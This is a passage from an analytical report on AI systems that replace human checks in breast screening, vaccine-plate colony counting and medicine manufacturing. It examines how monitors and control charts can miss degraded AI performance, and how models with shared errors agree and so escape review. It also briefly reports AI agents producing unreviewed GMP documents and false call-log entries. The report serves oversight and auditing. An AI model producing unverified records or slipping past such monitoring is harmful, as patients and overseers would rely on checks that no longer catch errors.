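| Nobody reads the normal-tagged exams, two people read the rest | 80 | Calculation from PRAIM |
| Nobody reads the normal-tagged exams, one person reads the rest | 40 | Not tested in PRAIM |

The UK trial will include 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). A programme desperately short of staff could adopt MASAI's arrangement now and cut its readings by 44%, with much better evidence than it would have for going further.

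A shortage of radiologists also makes it harder to switch the automation off. Vara's safeguard is a monitoring system called ATMON, which sets each site's cut-off and tracks changes in its equipment, daily performance, cancer detection and recalls. If any of these signals leaves its permitted range, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. A site that had gone from 200 readings per 100 exams to 40 would then need five times as many readings, possibly after its spare radiologists had left. Before relying on this safeguard, a programme should therefore make sure it can find the staff within days.

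Vara doesn't expect screening programmes to adopt unread reporting immediately, and national guidelines may not allow it. Its announcement gives neither the cut-off nor the limits that would trigger a return to full reading, and a programme would need both to judge the risk.

### Two counts within 5%

GSK's rule depends on whether two models agree instead of on a single score. To check its vaccine factories for contamination, GSK grows samples on plates of nutrient jelly and counts the colonies of bacteria or mould that appear. A missed colony could lead the company to release a contaminated batch.

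*Beyond Human Performance* (Mandal, Rachidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that counts colonies in photographs of plates. A vision-language model first checks whether the photograph is usable, and sends it to a person if glare, blur or condensation gets in the way. Then a conventional detector and GPT-4o count the colonies separately. If the counts are within 5% of each other, the software writes the result into GSK's quality records. If not, an expert counts the colonies, and the developers use the correction to retrain the detector. The whole process takes under ten seconds.

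An earlier version without the vision-language models halved the number of plates people had to verify. The new version reportedly cut that number by 85%, so people check about 15 plates in every 100 instead of 50.

The paper gives no error rate for the other 85. It reports that the detector missed 0.6% of colonies and had 2% false alarms in tests on more than 50,000 images. But those figures cover the whole test set, and the plates that pass the agreement rule are probably easier than average, so the detector should be more accurate on them. Those plates also include every plate on which both models made the same mistake.

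GPT-4o's results make the missing number more important. On 1,152 production plates, its count matched the reference on 800, or 69%. (The same row of results also lists 573 mismatches, so the two figures add up to more than the total number of plates.) If GPT-4o also matched the reference on 69% of plates in daily use, and agreed with the detector on 85%, then on at least 16% of plates (85 − 69) the two gave the same count and it didn't match the reference.

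The real share of wrong records is probably far smaller. The 1,152 plates may have been unusually hard, or a "match" may have required exactly the same number. Mandal and colleagues don't explain the difference. GSK could settle the question by having experts recount a random sample of automatic records.

The 5% tolerance also allows a larger difference on plates with more colonies. Below 20 colonies, the two counts must be identical, but at 200 they can differ by 10. If the limit for releasing a batch were 100 colonies, counts of 98 and 102 would be treated as agreeing even though they lead to opposite decisions. A better rule would send any plate near the limit to a person. The two models would also agree if both missed the only colony on a plate and counted zero.

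### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose two models each get 3% of 100,000 plates wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.03 × 0.03 × 100,000 = 90 plates. If a third of each model's 3,000 errors are on the same plates, both are wrong on at least 1,000. In general, for two models with the same error rate $p$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their errors,

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1 - p)$$

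A correlation of only 0.31 is enough to turn 90 into 1,000.

The two models can also both be wrong but give different counts, in which case an expert sees the plate. Independent errors often produce different counts, so fewer than 90 of those plates might get through. Shared errors are more likely to produce the same wrong count because they tend to have the same cause. For example, both models may count two colonies that have grown together as one.

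Shared errors also make the system look more efficient, because the models disagree less often and fewer plates go to experts. In the example, exactly one model is wrong on about 5,800 plates when the errors are independent, and on about 4,000 when a third of them are shared. A manager who tracked the share of automatic approvals would see an improvement, even though the number of wrong records had risen more than tenfold.

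A radiology study shows how easily models can come to share errors. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 34 language models 169 text-only multiple-choice questions, first without added evidence and then with a report of relevant evidence. Every model received the same report.

| Measure | Without the report | With the report |
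|---|---|---|
| Average share of models that were correct | 74% | 81% |
| Median share of models choosing the most popular answer | 85% | 97% |
| Questions on which the most popular answer was wrong | 16 | 20 |
| Questions with strong agreement on a wrong answer | 1 | 3 |

The evidence made the typical model better and the models more alike, but the most popular answer was wrong on four more questions, a difference that could easily be chance. The study does show that agreement can rise a lot without making the majority more accurate. On at least one question, the share of correct models fell by 79 percentage points, so about 27 of the 34 models switched away from the right answer after they were given the same report.

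Agreement among the models still helped indicate whether an answer was right. With the report, the median share of models behind the most popular answer was 97% when that answer was right and 59% when it was wrong. A rule that sent every question with weak agreement to a person would have caught many of the errors. It would have missed the few questions on which nearly all the models agreed on a wrong answer, and nobody would have had a reason to check those.

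GSK's two models use the same photograph, although they don't share a written report. A second photograph under different light would make them less likely to make the same mistake. Retraining alone won't fix shared mistakes, because the corrections come from plates that experts reviewed, and no expert sees a plate when both models make the same mistake on it.

### How a reliable system becomes unreliable

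An error rate measured before installation applies only while conditions stay roughly the same. Vara lists new equipment, new sites with different ways of working and changes in the screened population as causes of drift. The new German age limit changes the screened population. PRAIM included only women aged 50 to 69, and younger women tend to have denser breasts, so its results don't show how many cancers the software would tag as normal in women of 45.

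Mandal and colleagues list lighting, the colour of the nutrient jelly and the conditions in which colonies grow as things that can vary in GSK's factories. Staff who switch to a new jelly supplier might not think of this as a change to the inspection system. On other production lines, a new product variant could affect inspection in the same way.

The model can change too. Farajiamiri and colleagues point out that organisations switch suppliers, install new versions and send requests to different models to save time or money. During PRAIM, Vara updated its product ten times and the underlying AI models three times. The researchers knew about those updates, but a company that uses a model over the internet may not know when the supplier has changed it unless the contract fixes the version. Automatic retraining raises the same problem because the retrained detector is not quite the system the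 factory tested.

A hospital or factory can catch some silent changes by running a few hundred stored images with known answers through the system every night. If the scores change, the software has changed. Any new problem that leaves the scores the same probably comes from the scanner, the lighting or the cases.

### What a control chart can catch

The simplest check on live cases is a control chart, which plots a daily count and raises an alarm when it moves further than chance would explain. Suppose a system examines 1,000 cases a day and normally flags 5% of them. The usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the average:

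$$50 \pm 3\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 50 \pm 21$$

The chart raises an alarm when there are fewer than about 29 flags or more than about 71. If nothing has changed and the cases are independent, it raises a false alarm about once a year.

The chart detects large changes quickly. If a dirty lens raises the flag rate to 8%, the chart has almost a 90% chance of detecting it on the first day. If the rate rises only to 6%, about one day in twelve would go over the limit. Weekly totals are better for detecting small changes. For 7,000 cases, the limits are about 295 and 405 flags, and at a flag rate of 6% the total would exceed the upper limit in more than three weeks out of four.

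But a steady flag rate doesn't mean that the system is still finding the faults. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 daily cases are abnormal.

| Situation | Faults flagged | False alarms | Total flags | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 9 | 41 | 50 | 1 |
| After a change in lighting | 5 | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| System finds no faults at all | 0 | 41 | 41 | 10 |

In the second row, misses have risen fivefold, but the chart shows no warning. Even in the third row, where the system has become useless, 41 flags a day is well within the chart's limits. Most flags are false alarms, so a chart of total flags mostly measures false alarms.

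Charting confirmed faults is better, and ATMON does track the number of cancers detected at each site, but these numbers are small. The median site in PRAIM screened about 40,000 women in 20 months, which implies roughly 12 detected cancers a month. With three-standard-deviation limits, a monthly chart would raise an alarm only below 2 or above 23. If a new scanner caused the site to miss half the cancers it would otherwise detect, the count would average about six, and the chart would raise an alarm in fewer than one month in fifty.

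Vara could do better by combining several months of data, or by charting the scores, which are available for every exam on the day it is done. A sudden shift in the scores after a scanner replacement would be a good reason to return to full reading, even before anyone had counted missed cancers.

### Checking the cases nobody read

The cases a system flags don't directly show which problems it missed, so someone has to examine a sample of the cases it passed. That person shouldn't see the system's answer first, because reviewers tend to accept it.

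GSK could check the error rate of its automatic records, which the paper doesn't report, with little extra work. If experts recounted 3,000 automatic records and found no errors, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% were wrong. If 1% were wrong, the experts would find about 30 errors. At 100,000 plates a year, 3,000 recounts would cover about 3.5% of the year's automatic records.

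Breast screening is harder because missed cancers are rare. At PRAIM's rate of 45 in 262,055, a site that reread 1,000 normal-tagged exams would most likely find no cancers, even if the software had become several times worse. The sites would have to pool their results. Vara says its German customers screen more than 250,000 women a month. If all of them used automatic reporting and radiologists still read a random tenth of the normal-tagged exams, they would read about 14,000 a month and find around 29 cancers a year. A year of this would measure the rate of missed cancers to within about 36% either way, and programmes would keep nine tenths of the saving on those exams.

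Auditors can get more from the same effort by concentrating on exams just below the cut-off, where cancers are more likely. They then have to weight what they find. If they read one in 10 of the exams near the cut-off and one in 100 of the rest, each cancer in the first group stands for 10 and each in the second for 100:

$$\text{estimated misses} = 10 \times (\text{found near the cut-off}) + 100 \times (\text{found elsewhere})$$

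Without the weights, the audit would greatly exaggerate the overall miss rate.

The programme can also use interval cancers, which develop between screenings, as a check. Whenever a woman develops one, the programme can look up whether a radiologist read her last exam. This check doesn't depend on a radiologist spotting anything in an old image. But the cancer may appear up to two years after the exam, and by then thousands of other women may have had exams on the same scanner with the same version of the software.

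Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, just as user feedback revealed the switching between viewers in PRAIM. People outside the organisation may notice these problems first. The Next Web mentions that Healthwatch, which represents patients in England, found AI note-taking software putting wrong diagnoses into NHS records. Neither Vara's announcement nor GSK's paper includes incident records, so readers cannot tell from them how often ATMON has returned a site to full reading or whether GSK has ever had to correct an automatic count.

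A useful report would identify the software version, the scanner or camera, the score and the cut-off at the time. With those details, a hospital or factory can find the other cases the system handled under the same conditions and have people examine them. If the median PRAIM site found a fault that had begun three months earlier, and 57% of its exams had gone unread, it would have about 3,400 mammograms to recheck. It would need a plan for who reads them and what to tell the women who have already received a normal result.

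## What do the law and quality standards require?

Software that reads medical scans normally counts as a medical device, so a screening programme needs a certified product before it can leave mammograms unread by a person. Software that inspects ordinary goods mostly falls under contracts, quality standards and liability law. A factory usually needs only its customers' agreement to stop checking phone cases by eye, for example. Some factory systems, such as those that protect workers or inspect medicines, face stricter rules.

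| What the software does | Main EU rules | Outside check before use |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a CT report | Medical Device Regulation, plus the AI Act from August 2028 | Yes, of the software |
| Stops a robot when a person comes close | Machinery Regulation | Yes, for some machine-learning systems |
| Inspects vials of medicine | Good manufacturing practice | Regulators inspect the factory |
| Inspects brake parts | Customer contracts, usually with the car industry's IATF 16949 standard | Auditors and customers check the supplier |
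| Inspects phone cases | Contracts and liability law | Usually none |

### Medical software in Europe

The EU sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Software that informs a diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Makers of devices in class IIa or above need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to assess products.

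a2z Radiology AI has a class IIb certificate for its CT drafting software, even though the software looks for bleeding around the brain, which can be fatal. The condition that a doctor reviews the complete scan probably helps to keep it out of class III.

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including medical devices that use AI and need assessment by a notified body. The duties will therefore apply to most software that reads scans. The EU has postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026 (A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). AI in regulated products such as medical devices must now comply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. High-risk systems in areas such as recruitment must comply from 2 December 2027.

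The EU AI Act still covers medical devices directly, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the EU moved machinery to a part of the Act where only certain provisions apply directly. The European Commission must instead write the relevant requirements into machinery law, in time for them to apply from 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* describes the outcome for medical devices as only a "partial compromise".

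Systems on sale before the deadline don't have to comply until their design changes significantly. This helps makers of stable classifiers more than makers of agents whose language models change every few months.

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. It specifically mentions automation bias. A separate article requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

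Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risk and autonomy. It doesn't require a doctor to look at every image, so it doesn't rule out products such as Vara's. It also sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch. A hospital could train its radiologists about automation bias, give them an override button and satisfy the wording even if they still accepted most of the wrong drafts. Testing whether radiologists catch planted errors would give much better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate.

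### Getting permission in the United States

The US has three classes of medical device. Most imaging software is in class II and reaches the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If there is no such product and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

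Most of the AI devices that have come through these routes are for radiology. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) reports that the FDA's radiology panel had reviewed 1,094 of the 1,430 authorisation records counted up to the end of 2025.

A change to a device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the FDA. A maker can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The plan sets out the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass. For example, the maker of a nodule detector might plan to retrain it for new scanners and release an update only if sensitivity stays above 90% and specificity doesn't fall. If an update passes, the maker can release it without another FDA review.

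This works well for changes that the maker controls. It is less suited to an agent built on another company's language model, because that model can change without warning. The FDA considers this problem in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on which it invited comments until 19 October 2026. One idea in the paper is a voluntary, confidential file in which a language model's developer could describe the model and promise notice of updates. The device maker would still have to show that the finished product works.

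### How the FDA treats generative AI and agents

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none that uses generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) seems to contradict this by citing UpDoc, a product cleared in December 2025 that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. But the consultancy also describes UpDoc as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol, so the disagreement may be about what counts as a generative device. UpDoc doesn't read scans, so its clearance is weak evidence that the FDA would clear a device that writes free-text CT reports.

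The discussion paper proposes judging risk on two scales. One measures what the software does, from giving information to directing someone's action, acting under supervision and acting alone. The other measures how much harm a wrong output could do. Among the FDA examples that Innolitics lists, advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low on harm, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, although both only give information. A draft CT report would probably also rank high on harm, even if a radiologist signs it.

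For agents, the paper suggests testing whether they plan within safe limits, notice when a tool has failed, and stop for a person before doing something irreversible. The tests would cover the finished product as hospitals will use it, not the language model alone. They are sensible and match the failures in the experiments described earlier, but they are only suggestions. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA proposes no separate framework for agents, and that the two scales don't clearly correspond to the three device classes. Covington says formal policy could be months or years away.

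The most contested idea is to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests one fixed version on one group of patients. Lenz (2026) is more doubtful in *Regulating a Moving Target*, noting that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

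The trade makes the most sense for rare misses, but only if the maker rechecks scans that the system passed and doesn't just track flags and complaints. A fair version would specify, before the first sale, how many of those scans the maker must recheck.

Some of an agent's work may not need FDA permission. The agency's updated January 2026 guidance on decision support may relax the rules for software that summarises findings a radiologist has already written. According to AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, software that analyses the image itself still counts as a medical device. One agent can do both, so its maker has to work out which rules apply to each function.

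### Radiologists' own rules

Professional rules fill some of the gaps that device law leaves. The American College of Radiology (ACR) publishes practice parameters, which are recommendations for how radiologists should work. In its parameter on communicating findings, the ACR asks radiologists to go beyond the normal report when a finding is urgent, usually by speaking to the responsible doctor. They should record when, how and to whom they passed on the finding.

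The ACR also runs ARCH-AI, a recognition programme for departments that use AI. Participating departments agree to set up a group to govern their AI, keep an inventory of their software, test each product locally before using it and monitor the results. These are good practices for overseeing agents too, but joining is voluntary and the programme doesn't set a maximum miss rate.

The American College of Radiology (ACR) states that its practice parameters are not meant to establish a legal standard of care, but a lawyer may still ask why a radiologist ignored them.

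### What car makers demand from suppliers

Most large car makers require their suppliers to hold a certificate under IATF 16949, a quality standard for the car industry that builds on the general standard ISO 9001. No regulator has to approve a camera that inspects brake parts, but a supplier that loses its certificate can lose its customers, so the standard can affect suppliers as strongly as a law would.

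The standard requires statistical studies of the measurement systems that a supplier uses to control production. An AI inspection station therefore needs the kind of repeatability and agreement tests described in the section on testing. If a supplier uses parts with known defects to check an inspection device, it must identify and control those parts. The supplier must also verify that the software used for control is the specified version.

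That last duty could cause trouble for a factory that uses a language model over the internet. If the supplier updates the model on a Tuesday night and the factory doesn't notice until Friday night, a line that inspects two parts a second will have checked about 518,000 parts with a version nobody approved.

The factory then has to work out which parts are affected. IATF 16949 requires suppliers to be able to trace where a suspect batch starts and stops. If the station stores the software version with each serial number, the factory can isolate those 518,000 parts. Otherwise, it may have to treat every part made since someone last verified the version as suspect.

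The 2016 edition of the standard has no rules written specifically for AI. It doesn't cover how a factory should study an agent that takes different steps each time it inspects the same part, or whether the agent may change the machine that made the part. Customers can settle these questions in their contracts, but a small supplier may not have the expertise to propose good terms.

### Cameras that protect people

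The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers the safety of people around a machine. A camera that stops a robot when a worker's hand comes too close has a safety function, because its failure would endanger the worker, but a camera that rejects a scratched part does not.

If such a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", the maker needs an independent assessment. The regulation also requires records of how the system makes safety decisions, and of later versions of the safety software. People can disagree about whether "self-evolving" includes a model that learned during development but no longer changes in use. The maker of such a model should settle this with an assessment body before designing the product around either interpretation.

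A factory may buy a camera to find defects and later use the same images to keep people away from a press. Labeling the system "quality inspection" wouldn't necessarily protect the supplier from the AI Act's high-risk rules. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* warns that the ways a system could realistically fail, and not only its stated purpose, can make it high-risk.

### AI in medicine factories

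Makers of medicines must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of legal requirements and detailed guidance for production and testing. The EU is drafting an addition on AI, called Annex 22. A consultation on it drew about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final text by the end of 2026 (EMA's *Summary notes* (2026)). On 17 November, the trade newsletter Pharmaceutical Online still called it a draft (*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026)).

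The draft covers AI in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It applies to static models, which don't change while in use (PIC/S, the international body of medicine inspectors that consulted on the text with the EU). Scilife, a software vendor, gives the example of a camera that accepts or rejects each tablet. A conventional classifier could do this under the draft if its developers stopped training it before use and tested every new version.

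According to the draft, generative models and models that keep learning should not be used for critical tasks. European Pharmaceutical Review notes that the draft allows language models in non-critical work. GSK's colony counter would be hard to classify, because GPT-4o supplies one of its two counts and nobody checks the counts when they agree.

The ban may not last. Many commenters wanted rules based on the risk of each use instead of a ban on a technology, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* (2026). EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July to hear from experts, and its *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* describes the agency as still considering the question.

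Drapeau (2026) argues in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that lifting the ban would make little difference, because language models would struggle to meet the draft's other demands. A company has to show that its test cases were not used in training, but it rarely knows what a commercial language model was trained on. The model's explanations may be made up after it has answered, and the probabilities it gives don't measure whether its answers are true.

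The first objection is weaker for visual inspection than for text, because a factory can test a model on photographs of vials made after the model's release, which cannot have been in its training data. The other two objections are harder to answer. A factory could measure how often the model is right at each level of confidence, but it would have to repeat this whenever the model changed.

US rules on medicine production don't mention AI either. Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) argues that the existing rules are flexible enough to allow it if companies can justify and control each use.

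### The warning letter to Purolea

In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. It was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) calls it the first to cite a company for relying improperly on AI to meet its manufacturing duties.

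Purolea used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and master production records, and didn't properly review the documents. It also sold its products without first validating the production process, which means showing that the process would reliably produce what it should. The company told inspectors that it didn't know about this requirement because the agent had never mentioned it (FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026)).

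Besides the problems with AI, inspectors found insects and filth, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The case therefore doesn't show how the FDA would treat a careful company with a well-tested agent.

The letter's instruction is broad, though. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for its GMP work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against "Over-Reliance" on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reports similar remarks by the acting head of the FDA's drug centre and raises the question of how much review is enough. If a person has to check every output equally carefully, however reliable the system, an agent will save little time.

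Taken literally, the instruction might cover every accept-or-reject decision an agent makes on a production line. That would be surprising, since US rules have long allowed automatic equipment in drug production if the company checks it regularly. The letter is about documents, and it would help if the FDA clarified how far the instruction extends.

### Who pays for the harm?

The new EU Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. It can also order the maker to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the maker refuses.

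Under the directive, if CT software wrongly reports that a patient has no blood clot, the patient can claim against the software's maker because the software is the defective product. If an AI camera passes a faulty kettle that later burns someone, the defective product is the kettle, so its maker has to pay regardless of whether or how it was inspected. The kettle's maker can then try to recover the money from the camera's supplier under their contract.

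The directive covers injury and damage to private property, but not a factory's own business losses. If a faulty update makes an inspection agent scrap 20,000 good parts, the factory has to rely on its contract with the supplier. Many software contracts cap the supplier's liability, so buyers should compare the cap with what a week of such errors would cost.

Doctors and hospitals remain liable for negligence under national law. In the US, both malpractice and product liability are mainly matters of state law.

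### Case one: a CT report and a call to the ward

Suppose an agent reads a chest CT at two in the morning, drafts a report of a clot in the lungs, and records that someone has phoned the ward about it.

**Approval.** A radiologist has to review the scan and sign the report, which in the EU is a condition of using a product such as a2z's. In the US, the FDA hasn't authorised an agent that drafts free-text reports, so a hospital could use one only in research. No rule described here clearly requires anyone to approve the entry about the call.

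**Records.** From August 2028, the AI Act will require the system to log its activity automatically, and the hospital to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. But an injured patient can normally have up to ten years to claim under the Product Liability Directive, so a hospital would be wise to keep the software version, the original draft, the radiologist's changes and the evidence for the call for as long as it keeps the report. The ACR recommends that the entry for the call name the person who took it and give the time.

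**Liability.** If an AI agent's draft report misses a clot and the radiologist signs it, the patient may have a claim against the hospital for negligence and against the software's maker for a defective product. The radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the patient. If the hospital built the agent itself by connecting a certified detector to a language model, the hospital may count as the maker.

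A false record of a phone call could be as dangerous as a wrong draft, but it may count as administrative work, which device law doesn't cover. According to Covington, the FDA accepts that some agents won't be devices. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that many companies are focusing on administrative tools until the FDA clarifies its rules. In the Charité simulation, agents that read no images made serious errors in this kind of paperwork. A hospital shouldn't wait for a regulator. It can block the agent from logging a call unless the phone system shows one or a named person confirms it.

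### Case two: a batch of vials

Suppose an agent checks pictures of 50,000 filled vials, reads the laboratory results and the production record, and marks the batch as ready for sale.

**Approval.** In the EU, the agent can't release the batch, because a Qualified Person, a specialist with legally defined training and experience, has to certify each batch of medicine. The current GMP rules for computer systems, from 2011, require the software to let only a Qualified Person certify a release, with an electronic signature. In the US, the company's quality unit has to review the batch records before release. The agent can prepare the file in both places, subject to the draft Annex 22 in the EU if its work counts as critical.

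Whether each vial passes inspection is a separate decision, which a machine may make alone. EU rules for sterile medicines require automated inspection to find known defects at least as well as manual inspection does. Staff must test the machine with sample defects before it starts and at regular intervals during the batch. Article 14 requires neither the comparison with manual inspection nor the repeated tests.

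The company must keep the production record, test results, deviations from procedure and the name of the person who certified the batch. In the EU, it must keep these for at least a year after the batch expires or five years after certification, whichever is longer. It should also record the agent's version, each picture the agent rejected, and every document it used or failed to open, so that the agent's part can be traced.

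**Responsibility.** The manufacturer answers to the regulator and to patients, even if a software supplier caused the mistake. The Qualified Person can also face personal consequences for certifying a batch improperly. Both keep these duties even if a contract makes the supplier cover the cost.

Neither the EU rules nor the Purolea letter specifies how many of the original records a person must open before relying on an agent's summary. If the agent leaves out a failed sterility test, the summary may look complete enough that a Qualified Person who reads nothing else signs it. A company could measure this risk by giving its reviewers dummy batch files, each with one failed or missing test, and counting how many they catch.
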